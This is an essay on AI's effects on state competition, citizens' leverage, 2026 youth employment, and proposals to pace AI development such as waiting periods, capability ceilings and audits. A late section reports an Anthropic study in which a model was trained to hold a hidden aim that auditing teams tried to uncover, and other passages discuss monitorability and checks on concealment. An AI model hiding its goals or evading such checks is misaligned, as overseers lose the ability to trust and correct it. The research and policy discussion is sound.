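Even a government that wants to serve its people may be at a disadvantage if its rivals don't. Morgan MacInnes, Ben Garfinkel and Allan Dafoe make this argument in *Anarchy as Architect* (International Studies Quarterly, 2024). They think competition strongly influences how far states support human flourishing. In a passage quoted by Kulveit and colleagues, they write that under competition "what is effective becomes mandatory whether or not it is good for people." They also think a technology that looks beneficial can reduce welfare by making unequal states more competitive.

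Schools show how this could work. Suppose a country produces 100 units a year without public schools. Schools cost 10 units and raise output to 130, so the country has 120 left for everything else, including its army. A rival without schools has 100. If machines later do most of the work, schools might raise output only to 102. A country that keeps them would have 92 units left, and the rival could outspend it by about 9%. Schools might still be very good for the children, but they would no longer help the country compete.

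So far, competition seems to have favoured democracies. They have won 77% of their conflicts since 1815, compared with 45% for autocracies, according to The National Interest's *Why Democracies Dominate*. A study cited by von Knebel finds that becoming democratic raises a country's income per person by about 20%. The military record may exaggerate the advantage, because democracies seem to choose their wars more carefully.

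Automation's effect on democracies' advantage depends more on the reason for the advantage than on its size. If democracies do well because they have skilled workers and willing soldiers, automation threatens the advantage directly. If they do well because critics can stop a leader from starting a foolish war, the advantage could last. But von Knebel warns that AI might also help autocrats process information and make decisions, which they have traditionally done poorly.

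Governments can also change what competition rewards. Owen (2016) argues that rulers can shape the international environment so that their own kind of regime is more likely to survive. Democracies could, for instance, offer their best trade terms and military protection only to other democracies. This would work only while the democracies making the offer were strong enough for other countries to want it.

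### What people might keep

People would still own things and vote, and both would help them keep some influence, but ownership can lose its influence when the economy changes quickly. English landowners lost power to entrepreneurs during the Industrial Revolution despite starting far ahead. Transformer's *Would democracy survive an AGI-supercharged economy?* discusses a case for growth of 20 to 30% a year once AI can do every job. A person whose savings grow by 5% a year while the economy grows by 20% is 63% richer after ten years, but her share of the economy has fallen by about three-quarters. Someone who owned shares across the whole economy could avoid this, but many people own almost nothing.

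Votes don't lose power in this way, but they do depend on someone enforcing the result. A president who loses an election leaves partly because soldiers and officials won't help him stay. The effect of AI soldiers would depend largely on whose instructions they follow. If they obeyed only the president, they would remove that protection, but if they refused unlawful orders, they might protect elections better than people do.

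Aligned AI could also represent people directly. An AI delegate could read every proposed law, explain to its client how each would affect her, and negotiate on her behalf. AI might also help millions of people coordinate. Kulveit and colleagues themselves suggest developing such delegates. Delegates would help if government became too fast and complicated for people to follow. They would help less with the loss of leverage, because even an excellent delegate could get little for a client who has nothing to offer or withhold.

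People can have protection without doing paid work, as pensioners and children do. Compassion and law can sometimes override economic interest, as when Britain limited children's working hours in 1833, although children couldn't vote and factory owners wanted their labour. But children have parents, and pensioners can vote and often have working relatives. Workers also have a reason to protect pensioners, since most expect to be old one day. If nearly everyone lost their economic leverage at once, they could not rely on a large working population to protect them.

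A less comforting comparison is how rich countries treat poor foreigners, who have neither votes nor much leverage there. Governments of rich countries typically give well under 1% of national income in aid. But if growth were fast enough, even such a small share might be worth a lot. An economy growing by 20% a year would be about 100 times its present size after 25 years, and 1% of it would then be about equal to today's entire output.

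This is the strongest objection if the worry is poverty. It could still fail if AI companies outbid people for land and energy, since cheap entertainment doesn't make up for unaffordable food. People can also be rich without having influence. Kuwait's citizens remained among the best provided for in the world after the emir suspended the elected parliament in 2024. Kulveit and colleagues warn that broad redistribution would make people depend on the state just as it stopped depending on them. People would then be well off only as long as the government chose to keep paying them.

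### What the 2026 job figures show

AI has not caused widespread job losses in the United States so far, according to *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026). The paper uses payroll records for 3.5 to 5 million workers a month. Total employment in the sample rose by about 6% between November 2022, when ChatGPT came out, and June 2026. In the 20% of jobs most exposed to AI, employment rose by about 4%.

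Among workers aged 22 to 25, employment fell by about 11% in the two fifths of occupations most exposed to AI and grew by about 10% in the rest. Relative to its starting level, young workers' employment is now 19% lower in the exposed occupations than in the others, compared with 15% lower a year earlier. The gap comes mostly from firms hiring fewer young people, and it is concentrated in jobs where AI tends to do the task instead of helping a person do it. Older workers show no comparable gap.

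Brynjolfsson and colleagues don't claim that AI caused this. The gap shrinks when they account for how much education the jobs require, and it is smaller in national surveys. Some of the differences also began before ChatGPT. Their summary, *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers* (2026), adds that estimates adjusted for each firm's overall hiring now depend more on the choice of method.

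Google economists blamed interest rates for the earlier results, according to Fortune (2026). This explanation looks weaker now because the gap kept growing long after rates peaked. SIEPR, Stanford's economic policy institute, reports that other researchers found similar falls in hiring in the United States and Britain beginning in 2022, which is early for AI to be the whole explanation. In Denmark, Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard found almost no effect of AI chatbots on pay or working hours in 2025. Research on these effects is still at an early stage, as Brookings notes in *Research on AI and the labor market is still in the first inning*.

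Even if AI caused the whole 19% gap, the gap would be weak evidence about people's political influence. Suppose the young workers in exposed jobs earn 2% of all wages. If they lost 19% of their jobs, total wages would fall by less than 0.4%, and wage taxes by roughly the same share, so the government would depend on workers' taxes almost as much as before.

Strong job figures wouldn't be very reassuring either. Kulveit and colleagues present a simplified model in which wages rise while AI takes over more tasks, then collapse shortly before it can do the last ones, so people who watched only wages would see the problem very late.

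Jobs and influence can also change separately. A ministry could keep all its staff while they approved whatever an AI system drafted, and a country with few workers could remain under its voters' control. Labour's share of national income and the share of government revenue that comes from a few AI companies would be better indicators of people's influence than youth hiring. Kulveit and colleagues also propose tracking how many major corporate decisions are made mainly by AI systems, which would show a loss of control even if nobody had lost a job.

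## What to speed up, slow down or require in AI development

Tracking how much institutions still depend on people might give some warning, but it would not settle which AI work should go ahead or how fast. Some people want AI to advance quickly because people are dying now whose deaths it might prevent. Others would put protective technologies first, slow the most capable systems by law, or start by preparing the institutions that will have to cope with AI. A person can hold several of these views at once, though they compete for money and political attention.

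### The cost of waiting

About 60 million people die each year, mostly of diseases that become common with age. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) asks when people alive today should want superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human. He compares building it to risky surgery for a fatal condition, because a patient who refuses the surgery dies anyway. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares titled their 2025 book about superintelligence *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Bostrom answers that one could equally say "if nobody builds it, everyone dies" (quoted in Clark 2026, *Import AI 445*).

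Suppose a woman expects to live another 40 years without superintelligence. If it is built, she will live 1,000 years if it goes well and die at once if it goes badly. If she counts only expected years of life, she should accept any risk of death below 96%. Bostrom's models can also give later years less weight, but they still often favour accepting a high chance of catastrophe.

That doesn't mean she should want it today. Suppose launching now carries a 20% risk, and 0.75% of people die each year while the world waits. If we count only how many people alive today survive to benefit, waiting a year is worthwhile if it brings the risk below about 19.4%. If safety research removes 10% of the remaining risk each year, people should wait about ten years, until the risk is near 7%. If it removes only 2% a year, they should launch at once. The case against delay therefore depends largely on how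 much the delay would reduce the risk, which nobody can measure well.

All of this leaves out people who haven't been born. If humanity's survival would allow another 100 billion people to live, waiting a year is worthwhile even if it cuts the risk by only 0.05 percentage points. The forum version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* leaves minimising existential risk for future work, and Bostrom says in a reply to readers that he wouldn't argue that counting only existing people is the correct view. In *Full speed ahead*, Haggstrom still reads the paper as an argument for rushing, which he finds abhorrent in present circumstances.

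A defender can reply that waiting also puts future people at risk, because the danger from nuclear weapons and engineered viruses accumulates in the meantime. Bostrom also recommends moving quickly to human-level AI and then pausing briefly before full deployment. Marginal Revolution's *Optimal timing for superintelligence* (2026) quotes his slogan for this, "swift to harbor, slow to berth". He warns that a badly run pause could do more harm than good. He also accepts that if other medical advances were about to extend life, the best date could be much later, perhaps by fifty years.

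His argument works well against a long delay in which nobody uses the extra time, but it gives little reason to hurry now if AI companies are already close to the final stages of developing advanced AI, as some of their leaders believe.

### Protective technology first

In a 2002 paper on existential risks, Bostrom proposed slowing the development of dangerous technologies and speeding up beneficial ones, especially those that reduce the dangers of other technologies. He called this differential technological development. He thought no ban on a commercially valuable technology could be completely effective unless the technology needed rare materials or large factories, but that people could still influence how fast technologies developed and in what order.

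In 2022 Jonas Sandbrink and colleagues made the idea more precise by distinguishing three kinds of protection. A safety technology makes the risky thing less dangerous, such as a system that shuts down a nuclear reactor when it overheats. A defensive technology, such as a shelter, protects people even if the reactor fails. A substitute, such as wind power, provides the same benefit with less danger. Their timing relative to the dangerous technology matters, so delaying that technology can be useful even if it is certain to arrive, provided that protection arrives first.

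Vitalik Buterin, co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, made the idea more political in his 2023 essay *My techno-optimism*. He calls his version "d/acc", where "acc" stands for acceleration and "d" for both defensive and decentralised. He wants better air filtering, more secure software and tools for checking online claims, and he prefers defences that don't need a central authority to decide whom to trust. Defences such as air filters partly address the worry about the surveillance Bostrom discusses, because they protect people without monitoring them.

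It is hard to decide which technologies count as defensive. Nielsen (2024) points out in *Notes on Differential Technological Development* that Bostrom's 2002 list of technologies worth promoting included surveillance and superintelligence. Superintelligence was supposed to help against dangerous nanotechnology, but few people would put it on such a list today. Nielsen wonders how much the classification depends on which danger people are discussing.

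Buterin's other examples are no easier to classify. A missile shield looks defensive, but a country that feels safe behind one may be more willing to attack, and in 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to build almost none. Connecting brains to computers might help people keep up with AI, which is why Buterin likes the idea, or it might give companies a way to control people. Even a vaccine can help someone attack with a disease if they have vaccinated their own side.

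Someone also has to pay for protective technology, and the buyer may get only a small part of the benefit. For example, a school might be able to clean its air for £20,000 a year. It would save £5,000 in staff sick leave, and the pupils' families and everyone they meet would save £40,000. Society would gain £25,000 overall, but the school would lose £15,000, so it doesn't clean the air. Nielsen therefore sees the central problem as getting a liberal society's institutions, including the market, to favour protective technology. He admits that this leaves open how strongly to favour it and who should judge. He also notes that the approach uses more technology to solve the problems technology creates, which shifts power towards the people who build it.

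The idea can still be useful. Nielsen accepts that it is often clear whether existing technologies, such as fire-resistant building materials, are beneficial. For new ones, he suggests repeated assessments by independent people, perhaps using prediction markets. Governments can also pay for benefits that the buyer doesn't receive, as Britain does with its antibiotic subscriptions. Nielsen also thinks Bostrom dismissed bans too quickly, since a ban can leave most people better off even if it doesn't stop the most determined developers.

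### Amodei's five requirements

In his second essay on pacing, published on 30 November 2026, Amodei proposes slowing development of the most capable AI by law so that safety work can keep up. His proposal has five elements, which Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026) and the Russian agency ПРАЙМ's *Глава Anthropic предложил пять принципов законодательного регулирования ИИ* (2026) ("The head of Anthropic proposed five principles for AI legislation") describe in similar terms.

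| Element | What companies or the state would do | What is still open |
|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment | Companies assess a frontier model when they start to train it or use it internally as well as before release, and report serious incidents publicly | Who decides whether an assessment is good enough |
| Testing and auditing | Government or licensed outsiders test models, and the state can block release, training or internal use | How much risk is unacceptable |
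| Embedded evaluators | Independent experts work inside the company with access like an employee's | Which secrets the company may withhold |
| Waiting period | A much more capable model can't help improve later models for 60 to 90 days, and an agency can extend the wait | Which models count, and what counts as improving later ones |
| Pacing | An agency sets safety standards for each level of capability and blocks models that fall short | Where the levels are and how to measure them |

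For the last element, Amodei considered a limit on the computing power that companies may use for AI research. ПРАЙМ reports that he prefers capability levels because they reward a company for making its models safer and don't just slow it down. But computing power is easier to check. Inspectors can count chips and measure electricity use, much as satellites counted missile silos, while a capability test can miss something the model can do. A limit on computing power would also become less effective as researchers learned to get more from the same chips.

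The word "unacceptable" doesn't specify how large or how likely a harm must be. In October, Politico obtained a confidential draft bill from Anthropic. TechSpot's *Anthropic wants AI models blocked only if they threaten over $1 billion* (2026) reports that the draft would let the state block a model only if it threatened more than $1 billion in damage or more than 50 deaths or serious injuries. Such thresholds don't help much until someone also specifies how likely the harm must be. A 1% chance of killing a million people is much worse than a certainty of killing 60, but a regulator could prove the second more easily.

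Mowshowitz supports the requirements but thinks a determined company could game the risk reports. He notes that Anthropic has already written one safety framework to satisfy a California law and kept a separate one for its own use. He agrees with two of Amodei's other conditions, that states should remain free to pass stricter laws in most areas and that obeying the law shouldn't protect a careless company from being sued. Under the second condition, a company that gamed its reports could still be sued, though only after the harm had occurred.

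### How a waiting period would work

*Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing* (annawang, 2026), a forum post published three weeks before Amodei's essay, describes one way to enforce a wait. A company calculates a short fingerprint of the model's exact weights and files it with an auditor, which starts the waiting period. Changing a single weight changes the fingerprint, so the company can't wait with one model and then use another. The auditor learns nothing about the model from the fingerprint, which avoids the problem that made arms inspections so hard to agree on.

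The wait would begin at ten days and might rise to 90. It would apply once any version of a model was substantially more capable than the last model to complete its wait. A company that wrongly claimed an exemption would pay a penalty. The auditor could release one named version early in an emergency, for example to counter a harmful model that was already loose. Companies could keep training the same model during the wait. Otherwise, annawang argues, they would submit fewer versions for testing.

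A fingerprint proves when the wait began, but not that the company refrained from using the model during it. The embedded evaluators would have to check that against records of what the company was running. Anthropic's own 14-day version of the wait exempts safety and security research, and *Same Song, New Ticker* objects that Anthropic itself decides which research qualifies.

The wait may also delay superintelligence by less than the total time spent waiting. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, tested the rule in the AI Futures Project's model of AI progress. A 60-day wait delayed superintelligence by about four months, and a 14-day wait by 37 days. The delays are this short because research continues during each wait with the previous model, which is only slightly worse. If each new model doubled the speed of research, for example, a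 company would do 30 days' worth of work at the new speed during a 60-day wait, and so lose only 30 days. Over four generations of models, the delay would be 120 days.

Amodei hopes pacing can gain an extra year or two. On these figures, his waiting period would supply about a third of a year, but delay isn't its only purpose. Global News' *Anthropic looks to put ‘speed limit’ on AI improving itself, CEO says* reports his view that even a short wait stops a new model from immediately working on its successor. If testers find something alarming in those weeks, the agency can extend the wait.

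### A ceiling that rises

In a proposal that sounds stricter, Altman and Brockman say OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people superintelligence may become, because people might be unable to control even a perfectly aligned system if they couldn't understand it. The limits would rise as safety techniques and human abilities improved. At each threshold, developers would have to show that they had adequate safeguards before going further. The main test for the first threshold would be monitorability, meaning how well people can tell what a model is doing and why.

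OpenAI suggests measuring capability with perplexity alongside other tests, and has published its own models' results over time. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text, and a lower score is better. If a model gives the actual next word a probability of 1/2 and the one after it 1/8, the geometric mean is 1/4 and the perplexity is the reciprocal, 4.

Perplexity is a sensible way to compare models that read the same test text in the same form, but a poor way to compare a model with a person. In 2022 Buck Shlegeris and colleagues found that even small language models, far too weak to be dangerous, predicted the next word better than people did. A model can also do more with better tools or more time to think, while its perplexity stays the same. Companies required to stay above a certain perplexity might therefore improve their tools instead.

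NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026) quotes Altman calling the proposal a "high-level idea" whose details will matter a lot. The proposal names no agency, auditor or penalty. Neither company has clearly defined when a system is too capable to deploy, and Business Standard adds that there is no common way to decide whether a model can safely help train its successor. Governments would also have to decide whether the rules applied across borders.

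Amodei's plan is closer to something a legislature could pass, but unlike OpenAI's ceiling, it doesn't address whether there should be any AI so far beyond people that no safeguard is enough. Congressman Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders have a bill that would permanently ban AI too powerful for people to control, Common Dreams reports. Mowshowitz wants Amodei to say whether he would support an indefinite pause if every relevant party, including China, joined it. If he would, his disagreement with supporters of a ban is mainly about diplomacy; if not, it is about whether the benefits justify the risk.

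Leicht (2026) complains in *Putting Pacing Into Practice* that nobody knows what pacing AI development would mean in practice, and predicts that politicians will adopt a flawed version if nobody prepares a better one. They may do so fairly soon, because Democrats take control of both houses of Congress in January. Stanton (2026), in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, expects them to be more willing to pass an AI law. President Trump could still veto it.

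### Preparing the institutions

In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), Will MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse are less concerned with how fast AI improves than with what would follow. They think AI could compress a century of technological progress into a decade. If the twentieth century had happened ten times as fast, the three years between the start of the Manhattan Project and the bombing of Hiroshima would have lasted less than four months, and the Cuban missile crisis would have been over in about 31 hours. Kennedy first leaned towards an air strike and took about five days to settle on a blockade instead.

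They list problems that such a decade could bring besides AI escaping control, including new weapons, small groups seizing power, rights for digital minds and the ownership of resources in space. They want people to start work now on rules for these problems and on AI tools that help officials make decisions, because governments would face many of the problems at once while parliaments and courts still worked at the old speed.

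The obvious objection is that people could leave most of this to the AI. If aligned superintelligence arrives, it should design better institutions than anyone can today, and early plans may turn out to be about the wrong problems. MacAskill and Moorhouse agree that some problems can wait. Others would arrive before such AI did, or before anyone had reason to trust it. Some agreements are also easier to make early, while nobody knows who will benefit from breaking them. In 1967 governments agreed that no country could claim the Moon, two years before anyone landed there. (The agreement has held, but no country has yet had much to gain by breaking it.)

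Preparation is the least controversial of the four approaches, perhaps because it requires so little of the companies building AI. But if progress is as fast as MacAskill and Moorhouse fear, it will be hard to prepare in time without also slowing AI, which gives them a good reason to support something like Amodei's waiting period. Amodei also has a good reason to support their work, because extra months would achieve little if governments failed to use them to prepare, as they usually do between epidemics.

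### How to judge a piece of AI work

A company or funder usually has to choose between particular projects. Five questions help:

1. Whom does it empower? The people who get the best version first may not be the ones for whom the developer intended it.
2. Does defence gain more than offence, once both sides have it?
3. Would it happen anyway, and how soon?
4. Does its effect last after rivals and institutions have adapted?
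5. Can people reverse it if the judgement turns out to be wrong?

The ranking of projects can change a great deal depending on how soon the work would happen anyway. Suppose one project is worth 100 points for each year that people have it, but a grant brings it forward by only a month. Another is worth ten points a year, and a grant brings it forward by three years. The grant adds about eight points in the first case and 30 in the second. The same calculation applies to harm, so a small contribution to a dangerous and crowded field may do little damage. But every company in the field could use that excuse, and together they could do a lot of damage.

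Reversibility matters most when the other answers are uncertain. A company can withdraw a product that runs on its own computers, but it can't take back model weights it has published. It could first offer the product to a few users and learn from that before publishing the weights.

Coding agents, which are AI systems that write, run and correct programs, do badly on some of these questions. Many people can use them, but AI companies get the best ones first and use them to build better AI. According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, its engineers now ship eight times as much code per quarter as they did between 2021 and 2025. Code output is an imperfect measure of progress, but according to Business Standard, METR reported in November that Anthropic's models were improving at well-defined tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, partly because of help from AI. Several companies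 already sell coding agents, so a grant to improve them in general would do little to speed up their development.

How much AI helps with cyber defence depends on who is using it. Anthropic fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its own systems this autumn, Global News reports. A hospital with one computer technician can't do that, and attackers can use the same kind of AI agent that repairs software to search for flaws in the hospital's systems. This suggests subsidising agents that repair old software for hospitals and water companies, while requiring a waiting period before new models are used in AI research. This recommendation could be wrong if the repair agents soon prove just as good at breaking in.

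Forecasting tools are cheap, and most would arrive anyway because investors pay for them. But a trader's advantage disappears once other traders have the same tool, and more accurate estimates of rivals' progress could make AI companies less careful. Forecasts of a policy's effects or an outbreak's spread earn much less, so public money could bring them forward by years. A health ministry can also stop using a bad forecasting tool, at least while it still employs people who can make forecasts without it. The biggest uncertainty is whether ministers would act on the forecasts. A funder could test this cheaply by asking a ministry to say in advance what it would do if the forecast risk reached a given level.

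### When safety research speeds up capability

Interpretability research, which studies what happens inside a model, looks like the easiest case for speeding up. It could help evaluators, regulators and the public find out whether a model is hiding something. In 2025 Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic trained a model to have a hidden aim and asked four teams to discover it. The three teams that could examine the model's weights and training data succeeded, while the fourth, which could only use the model as a customer would, failed. Access to the training data also helped, so the success wasn't due to interpretability alone. A method that works on one model may also fail on a later one. Companies have some reason to pay for this work, but they will probably fund less of it than the public would want.

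But understanding a model also helps people improve it. In 2022, Daniel Fu, Tri Dao and colleagues used a test from interpretability research to find an ability that a faster type of language model lacked, and then added it.

The best-known example comes from another kind of safety work. In 2017 Paul Christiano and colleagues taught a simulated robot to do a backflip by repeatedly asking people which of two video clips looked better. They wanted a way to give AI goals that are hard to write down. Five years later OpenAI used the method on language models. People preferred the answers of a model trained this way to those of the original GPT-3, which was more than a hundred times as large. The method then helped make ChatGPT a product, and ChatGPT did a lot to start the race.

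Somebody would probably have found the method anyway, since companies badly wanted models that followed instructions. Still, it shows that a safety motive doesn't make a project protective. A project is protective if it speeds up protection more than it speeds up danger. Suppose dangerous AI is eight years away and adequate protection is ten, leaving a gap of two years. A result that brings protection forward by two years and the danger by six months shrinks the gap to six months. If it instead brings protection forward by one year and the danger by eighteen months, the gap grows to two and a half years, even though protection arrives sooner than it would have.

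Nobody knows these numbers in advance, but researchers can improve the odds. A test that detects deception adds less to a model's usefulness than a training method that makes the model follow orders does. Researchers can also show a sensitive finding to other safety teams before publishing it, as the Microsoft team did with the makers of DNA screening software. But outside researchers, who find many of the mistakes, then see the work later or not at all.

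Companies may also respond to better safety techniques by taking more risk. *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* concludes that spreading safety techniques may not always reduce existential risk, because selfish developers who value their own survival should accept bigger gambles than humanity should. If a company is willing to run a 10% risk and a new technique cuts the risk from its next model to 5%, it may build a more powerful model that brings the risk back to 10%. A legal standard could prevent this by limiting the risk a company may take, so that better techniques make its models safer instead of only more powerful.

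AI now does some safety research. Noahpinion's *Should we pace AI self improvement* describes a project on an open safety problem in which Anthropic's models achieved a 97% improvement and two human researchers achieved 23%. Each had five to seven days. Two people are a very small comparison group, but if the result holds up, exempting safety research from a waiting period would let a new model do useful protective work immediately. It would also let the model practise designing and running experiments on AI, the same skills it would need to build its successor. An evaluator could check how the company used the results, including whether any went into the next model before the wait ended.
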